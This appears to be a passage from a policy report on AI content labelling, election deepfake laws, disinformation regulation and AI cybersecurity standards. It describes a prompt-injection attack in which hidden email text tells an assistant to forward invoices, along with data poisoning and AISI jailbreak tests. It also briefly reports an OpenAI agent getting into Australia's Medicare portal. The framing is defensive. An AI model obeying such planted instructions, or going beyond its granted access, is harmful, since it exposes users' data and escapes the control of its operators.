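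A voluntary code of practice spells out the duties. Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains that no single technique meets the law's requirements, so signatories generally use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also offer detection tools, usually free of charge, and make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027. A newspaper could then check a photo without using a separate tool for each developer.

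About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The Commission's list does not include xAI, which makes Grok. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

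Those national authorities do most of the enforcement, and the maximum fines are the same as for high-risk systems. The AI Office is responsible for some systems, such as those whose provider also made the underlying model. Providers of systems already on sale in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so the EU has no meaningful results yet.

China started earlier. Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025, as Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) describes. AI services must add a visible label and hidden metadata. Platforms check uploads and sort them into three groups:

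- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-made, the platform labels it as such.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares that AI made it, the label says that the file may be AI-made.
- If the platform finds only traces of AI, the label says that it suspects AI.

To keep costs manageable, China's regulator did not require detection of AI-generated content, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. If a dishonest user posts a fake without metadata, it can therefore go unlabeled.

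Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that the large AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months. The state news agency also cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who say that tracing the source of a fake news story in one cross-border case took 12 hours, compared with an average of 72 before. They found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40%, which could mean that people recognise more fakes or that they have become more sceptical of all content.

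Sellers also began offering tools to remove labels. Xinhua's reporters found some for as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and experts described how people wipe the metadata, convert a file several times and post it on another platform.

In one campaign, Chinese regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April 2026 they also punished the video editor CapCut, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). All three belong to ByteDance, so the rules reach the country's largest technology companies. The penalties for these services were mild, ranging from formal interviews to warnings, although the regulator also punished the individuals responsible.

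India's rules on synthetic content, which amend its rules for online platforms, took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that create synthetic content must label it prominently and add permanent metadata where technically possible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer, which goes further than China's rules. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped this after the industry objected.

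A platform that knowingly ignores the Indian rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Under the same amendments, platforms must obey a removal order from a court or the government within three hours, down from 36. A platform can hardly examine a disputed video in that time, so it will probably delete some lawful ones to be safe.

### Bans on election deepfakes

Some governments go beyond labels during campaigns, when a fake can do its damage before anybody corrects it.

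| | South Korea | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law targets | Realistic AI-made campaign material, even with a label | Realistic online election material showing a candidate saying or doing something that did not happen | Deepfakes of candidates that people spread to affect the result |
| When | The last 90 days before the vote (earlier, a label is enough) | From the formal start of the election until polls close | During election campaigns |
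| Who acts | National Election Commission | Returning Officer, the official who runs the election | Police examine the recording at the candidate's request, and platforms must then remove it within two days |
| Maximum penalty | Seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won | S$1 million for a platform, and 12 months in prison for an individual | Seven years in prison for spreading a deepfake, and a fine of NT$10 million for a platform |

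South Korea has the longest record of enforcing a ban on election deepfakes. Its election commission counted 388 violations around the April 2024 general election and more than 10,000 around the June 2025 presidential election. The ban did not stop people from making deepfakes, although part of the increase may come from more thorough searching. The commission mostly asks platforms to delete the material.

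Singapore first applied its ban in the general election of May 2025. The authorities' best-known orders in that campaign enforced a different rule, which bars foreigners from publishing election advertising. They ordered Meta to block Facebook posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean, who had posted under their own names and without deepfakes.

Twenty-eight US states have laws on AI in political advertising, and most require disclosure instead of banning anything, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Many of these laws apply only to campaigns, so other social media users can spread the same material. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) gives an example of minimal disclosure. A Republican committee made a fake video of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico speaking to the camera, with "AI generated" in small type in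 a corner. The words came from posts Talarico had written years earlier.

### Duties on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. For example, a platform might find that groups of fake accounts can easily push a video into its recommendations, and change how it ranks videos in response. The DSA does not make false statements illegal. The European Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

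Companies that sign the EU's disinformation code make specific promises, such as cutting off advertising income for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers data. The code began as a voluntary agreement among companies in 2018. Since July 2025 it has been an official code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so independent auditors check whether signatories keep to it. Companies can still leave the code, as X did in 2023, but they remain subject to the DSA.

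In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for its surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The European Commission then opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough to limit such manipulation. The allegations concerned coordinated accounts and undeclared payments to influencers, so a law against deepfakes would have made little difference.

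The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X sold blue checkmarks without properly verifying who was behind the accounts, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. None of these findings depended on whether any post was true. US officials nevertheless called the fine censorship, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

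### Agencies that expose foreign operations

The EU's diplomatic service has tracked Russian disinformation since 2015 and now uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The term covers manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour by foreign actors, even if it is legal and involves no false statement. Analysts look for signs such as accounts posting the same text at the same moment. In its March 2025 report, the service described 505 incidents involving about 38,000 channels.

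Since 2022, the Russian operation Doppelganger has copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* and filled the copies with invented articles. The EU imposed sanctions on people and companies behind it in 2023, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of its domains in 2024. Exposure and sanctions made the operation harder to run, but it continued at new web addresses.

France has had its own agency, VIGINUM, since 2021. It publishes technical evidence, for example on a network of 193 websites that spread pro-Russian content, so that journalists can check its conclusions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Democracy Shield to connect such national efforts. The plan includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where member states can share warnings, and a network of independent fact-checkers. Participation is voluntary, so the centre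 depends on governments' willingness to share information.

Taiwan faces a more constant campaign, mainly from China. In 2024 its National Security Bureau counted 2.16 million pieces of "controversial information", up from 1.33 million in 2023, and more than 28,000 fake accounts. The bureau decides what counts as controversial, so the figures indicate the trend more reliably than the exact scale.

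Taiwan's ministries try to publish short corrections within hours, and volunteer groups check rumours that people forward to them from messaging apps. Under a 2020 law, people who campaign on the instructions or with the money of a hostile foreign power face up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that link, which is difficult when the money and orders come through intermediaries.

### Why the United States and Australia drew back

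In 2025, the Trump administration closed or reduced most of the federal offices that worked on foreign influence. The attorney general dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February to free resources and end "risks of further weaponization". The cyber defence agency suspended staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which he accused of spending millions to silence Americans.

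The centre's legal task was to counter foreign propaganda, but it had given a small grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that also rated American conservative news sites as risky for advertisers. The centre said the money was for work abroad. The grant gave conservative critics a real example, but it is a weak reason for closing the FBI task force, which warned companies about foreign operations.

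A 2024 bill in Australia would have let the country's media regulator enforce standards on how platforms handle misinformation, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The bill covered content that was "reasonably verifiable" as false and likely to contribute to serious harm, such as damage to public health. Opponents said that officials would end up deciding which opinions were false, and that the exemption for professional news media gave journalists more freedom than other citizens. The government withdrew the bill in November 2024 because it had no majority in the Senate.

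### Who decides what is false?

Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets any minister declare a statement false and order its author to publish a correction. The author can appeal to a court, but normally has to publish the correction first. The first order went to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had criticised the government's influence over state investment funds. Several other early orders targeted opposition figures or critical websites. The government answers that a correction leaves the original post online for readers to judge.

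In 2022, Turkey made spreading false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Two months later, the police arrested the journalist Sinan Aygül over a report on the alleged sexual abuse of a girl by police officers and soldiers, although he had already withdrawn the report and apologised. A court sentenced him to 10 months. In 2023, India's government adopted a rule that let it mark online statements about its own work as false. The Bombay High Court struck the rule down in 2024 after a comedian sued.

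China shows how labelling can become part of wider censorship. Three weeks after the labelling rules took effect, the same regulator began a campaign against "pessimistic" content such as complaints about bosses, according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that a February 2026 campaign targeted AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments". In June, the regulator punished accounts for AI-made stories that it said had damaged the military's image. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the removed items were deceptive rather than merely unwelcome.

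Democracies' laws against disinformation can overreach too. In 2024, California banned deceptive election deepfakes after a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice spread widely. The video's creator sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down the ban for violating freedom of speech. He also blocked a companion law requiring platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with federal rules on platforms' liability.

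### Rules on source and identity

A common reply to these objections is that a state can punish deception about who is speaking without judging what they say. The operators of Doppelganger impersonated *Le Monde*, and anyone can establish that without deciding who is right about the war in Ukraine. The same applies to fake accounts, hidden foreign payments and fabricated recordings of candidates.

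Singapore has one law against falsehoods and another against deepfakes of election candidates. Under the falsehoods law, a minister may have to judge a claim about how the state manages public money, even though the government has an interest in the outcome. Under the deepfake law, an official has to establish whether a candidate really said something, and the candidate can usually provide evidence. The deepfake law can still be abused, for example by a candidate who denies a genuine recording, so Singapore also punishes candidates who make false declarations.

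Officials don't always respect the distinction. In December 2025, the EU sanctioned Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel who appears in the media under his own name. It accused him of acting as a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda and cited his claim that Ukraine had provoked its own invasion to join NATO. The published reasons relied heavily on his opinions, and the EU sanctioned him without a trial, although he can challenge the sanctions in its courts. If the EU had evidence that Russia paid or instructed him, publishing it would have made the case much stronger.

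Rules about the source of a message also permit a lot of disinformation. A politician who lies under their own name breaks none of them, and neither does a campaign whose chatbot discloses that it is an AI and then invents statistics. Voters, journalists and opponents have to deal with those lies, which is harder if the chatbot makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Anonymity also needs protection, because dissidents use false names just as paid foreign agents do. A narrower rule could cover only coordinated networks and people who hide that they work for a foreign state, and require the authorities to publish their evidence, as VIGINUM does. A court could then check whether an account was part of such an operation without ruling on the politics of its posts.

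## What cybersecurity measures accompany AI testing?

UK AISI's hacking tests measure what a model could do to a network, but somebody still has to protect the networks that people depend on. States pursue three aims here:

- protecting AI systems themselves from attack
- using AI to find and repair weaknesses in other systems
- limiting the help that attackers get from AI

The last two can conflict, because a model that finds flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for someone who wants to blackmail the hospital.

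### Guidance on protecting AI systems

Agent hijacking relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has put into the text it reads. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data to change its later behavior. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives both as reasons why AI needs its own security rules in addition to those for ordinary software.

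NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies already use for their computer systems. A control is a single requirement, such as recording who opened a file. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of technology by selecting the relevant controls and adding advice on how to apply them. NIST plans five overlays for AI, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. Organisations don't have to use them.

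NIST's broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that any organisation should aim for, such as controlling who has access to what. It describes what AI changes about these outcomes under three headings: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Defend" for using AI in defence, and "Thwart" for withstanding attackers who use AI. It also proposes a priority for each outcome under each heading, from 1 (the most urgent) to 3.

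NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 as a programme of work, which does not yet include requirements or recommendations for organisations. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* lists it alongside projects on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, according to Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity*.

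The British government published a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology. The resulting standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal.

| Document | Latest version | Status in early December 2026 |
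|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays for AI | Concept paper (August 2025) and an outline for predictive AI (January 2026) | No full draft yet |
| NIST cybersecurity profile for AI | Preliminary draft (December 2025) | Comments closed in January, and NIST was still reviewing them in November |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | No single document | Under way, with a draft classification of attacks on agents out since November |
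| UK code of practice | Final (January 2025), voluntary | Update to match the ETSI standard promised, but not published by May 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final (adopted December 2025) | National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it |

The overlays are well behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft in autumn 2025. NIST (2026) then planned the first two volumes for the end of June 2026, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October, still lists only the concept paper and the outline. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. An organisation that wants to secure an agent now will therefore get more from the ETSI standard.

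Following that standard does not by itself give companies the EU's presumption of conformity. In January 2026, ETSI was still working on a document about checking whether a system meets the requirements, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Securing an email assistant

Suppose a building firm gives its office manager an AI assistant that reads her email, drafts replies and adds appointments to her calendar. A fraudster then sends her an email that includes an instruction in white text, which she cannot see, for the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. NIST's examples of AI agents include a similar office assistant, ExecutiveGov reported.

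A firm that followed ETSI's principles and NIST's drafts would do roughly the following:

1. **Plan for attacks.** The firm considers how someone could misuse the assistant and names a person who is responsible for it. Anyone can send email to the manager, so hidden instructions would be near the top of the list.
2. **Give the assistant its own account.** If it used the manager's password, the records would show her forwarding the invoices.
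3. **Limit its permissions.** The assistant can read new messages and save drafts, but it can't send anything or open the accounts folder.
4. **Check the supplier.** The firm records which model and instructions the assistant uses. If the supplier trained it further on the firm's old email, the fraudster could have poisoned the training data by sending many messages beforehand, so the firm asks which data the supplier used.
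5. **Test it.** Staff or an outside tester send the assistant trick emails, as CAISI did in its replica office.
6. **Watch it in use.** The system raises an alarm if the assistant tries to contact an unfamiliar address.
7. **Prepare for failure.** Staff know how to cut the assistant's access, find the cause in the logs and go back to a version that worked.
8. **Clean up.** When the firm stops using the assistant, it deletes the stored emails.

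These steps may not stop the model from obeying the white text, but they limit the damage when it does. With the permissions in step 3, the fraudster gets at most a strange draft that the manager has to approve. If hidden instructions worked in only 2% of emails, a fraudster who sent 100 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Strict permissions therefore protect the firm better than a model that is merely good at spotting tricks.

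Requiring approval for every draft is inconvenient. A manager who has to approve 60 drafts a day will probably stop reading them carefully, and firms will be tempted to let the assistant send routine replies itself. As a compromise, firms could let it send known customers replies without attachments and keep approval for everything else.

NIST's draft overlay outline assumes that an organisation already has a security programme and a standard set of controls, which is reasonable for a federal agency but not for a building firm with 12 employees. Its draft profile gives identities and permissions priority 1 for AI systems, but incident response plans only priority 3. NIST would have good reason to raise the priority of incident response after agents in cyber tests affected real organisations in the summer of 2026. It held working sessions on the profile in April and May, before those incidents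 became public.

### Using AI to find flaws in British government systems

On 12 October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that ministers would lead the "urgent use" of frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Government teams had already found more than 400 software flaws with AI, and the average time to fix certain weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight.

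The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre organised weekly events for nine departments, where teams got access to frontier models and built their own tools to search the departments' public code. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports 407 findings, including ways to get around a login or run an attacker's code. Some were already known and covered by other security measures. The departments fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws that they considered exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had used them.

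One team ran conventional scanning programs, then had AI models check the results, combine separate findings into possible attack routes and confirm which would work. Another built a six-step chain in which each step challenged the one before. The models could trace a weakness from one service into another, which conventional scanners can't do.

The project cost only £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Staff time matters because the agents reported possible flaws faster than people could check them. The organisers expect the next big job to be fitting AI-written repairs into the departments' work without overwhelming reviewers.

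The UK government's February press release *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* reports that repair times fell from 50 days to eight and credits an automated monitoring service. It doesn't mention AI, so AI does not seem to have caused the faster repairs. The service scans the systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness, alerts the right people, explains how to fix each problem and follows up until it is fixed.

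The figure is also a median, and it covers only faults in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numbers that computers use. An attacker could exploit such a fault to send people to a fake government website. For other weaknesses, the median fell from 53 days to 32, a cut of 40%, compared with 84% for DNS faults. Much of the gap is probably because correcting a DNS record is often a small change, while fixing a software flaw usually requires a new version that staff have to test.

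The government has since expanded the AI searches. On 1 December it confirmed that the Project Dromos pilot had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 departments, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) reports that parliamentary documents list 1,352 flaws from two pilots in 548 collections of code, or about 2.5 per collection. This total may include the 407 from the earlier events. The government is adding £24 million to extend the tools to more systems.

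### The UK bill and action plan

Narayan also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon". It is separate from the Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers public services and includes £210 million of investment. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, is to lead a cross-government programme to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, including those that use AI.

The government also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. The bill would update the security duties of essential services and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Narayan described the amendments only in outline, saying they would cover "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", reducing risks from AI in essential services, and reviewing serious AI incidents afterwards.

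Security companies responded mostly to details the announcement left open. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines an incident. He also wants organisations to monitor agents while they run, because it took months to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal. Richard Wainwright of Okta wants the bill to consider kill switches, while Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation. These companies sell security products and so have an interest in what the law requires, but the EU's AI Office, in its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic, has already encountered the problem Swaelens describes.

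### Automated repair in the United States

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

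These results are better evidence on repair than the British ones, because a planted flaw has a known answer. They are more than a year old, so current models would probably do better. But the systems worked on open-source programs chosen for the contest. An old government benefits system with missing documentation would be harder to repair safely, because a bad repair could stop payments.

AI can also help defenders after an attack has begun, for example by picking out the serious alerts among thousands. Megas and colleagues treat training analysts to recognise invented or manipulated answers before acting on them as a top priority. An attacker who knows that an AI system sorts the alerts could also try prompt injection on it, so defensive AI needs the same protection as the email assistant.

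### Staged access to cyber-capable models

Safeguards such as refusals are one way developers keep their models from helping attackers. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports UK AISI's December 2025 finding that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for newer models, compared with minutes for older ones. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Refusals therefore slow attackers down, but a developer whose model is very capable at hacking may not want to rely on them.

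The alternative is staged access. The developer first gives the model to selected defenders, such as banks, software companies and government agencies, and releases it more widely later, often with stronger safeguards. The defenders use the head start to fix flaws the model finds. Anthropic did this in September, when it launched Mythos 5.1 only for a group of US organisations.

A hospital outside the group can benefit too, because it may use the same operating system as a bank inside the group and receive the same repair. But nobody checks the hospital's own software. The repair can also put the hospital at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this comparison faster. A hospital that takes a month to install the update is exposed during that month.

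Exclusion can also come without warning, as it did with the June export order on Anthropic's models. At the time, Infosecurity Magazine could not determine how the order would affect the British events, where at least one team had built its tools around Claude.

The British experience suggests that lacking the newest model is less of a disadvantage for scanning code than for carrying out attacks with many steps. The organisers found that, with well-designed tools, many models at or near the frontier were similarly good at scanning code, so a team without the newest one could still find many flaws. But in April only Mythos Preview could complete the multi-step attack on UK AISI's simulated company network. Defenders without such a model can't easily rehearse the attacks they may soon face.

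A head start also helps only if defenders can fix flaws before it ends. British public bodies take a median of 32 days to fix flaws outside DNS, so if they had 30 days' notice, the length of the US government's testing window, about half of those flaws would still be open. A longer head start would help them but leave excluded organisations without the model for longer. Developers could lessen this disadvantage by choosing partners according to how many people depend on them, regardless of country, and by publishing the date of wider access in advance.

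### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders have some advantages. They have the source code, which outsiders usually lack, and can search it first. The British searches cost little. Once a department repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it there again. AI also lets a small team search far more code than it could read.

Attackers, however, need only one way in, while defenders have to find and close many, test repairs and keep services running. In UK AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network for about $50, which suggests that skilled attacks may soon be cheap too. There are also signs of this outside tests. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said there were indications that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, and he ordered a review of government defences. He spoke only of indications,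 so the case is weak evidence of how much difference AI made.

Whether AI helps an organisation more than its attackers seems to depend mainly on how quickly the organisation can fix the flaws it finds. A software company with automated tests and its own engineers probably gains more than its attackers do. Many public bodies are in a worse position. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in January 2025 that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to Computer Weekly's *NAO*. The government also didn't know how vulnerable at least 228 of its old IT systems were.

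Where organisations lack the staff to fix the security flaws they already know about, AI models are likely to help attackers more than defenders over the next year or two, even if both get the models on the same day. These organisations would benefit more from hiring people to fix known flaws than from finding another thousand. The government's new Cyber Profession, a programme to recruit and train security staff, may therefore improve its defences as much as using AI to search for flaws, although recruiting and training staff takes longer.
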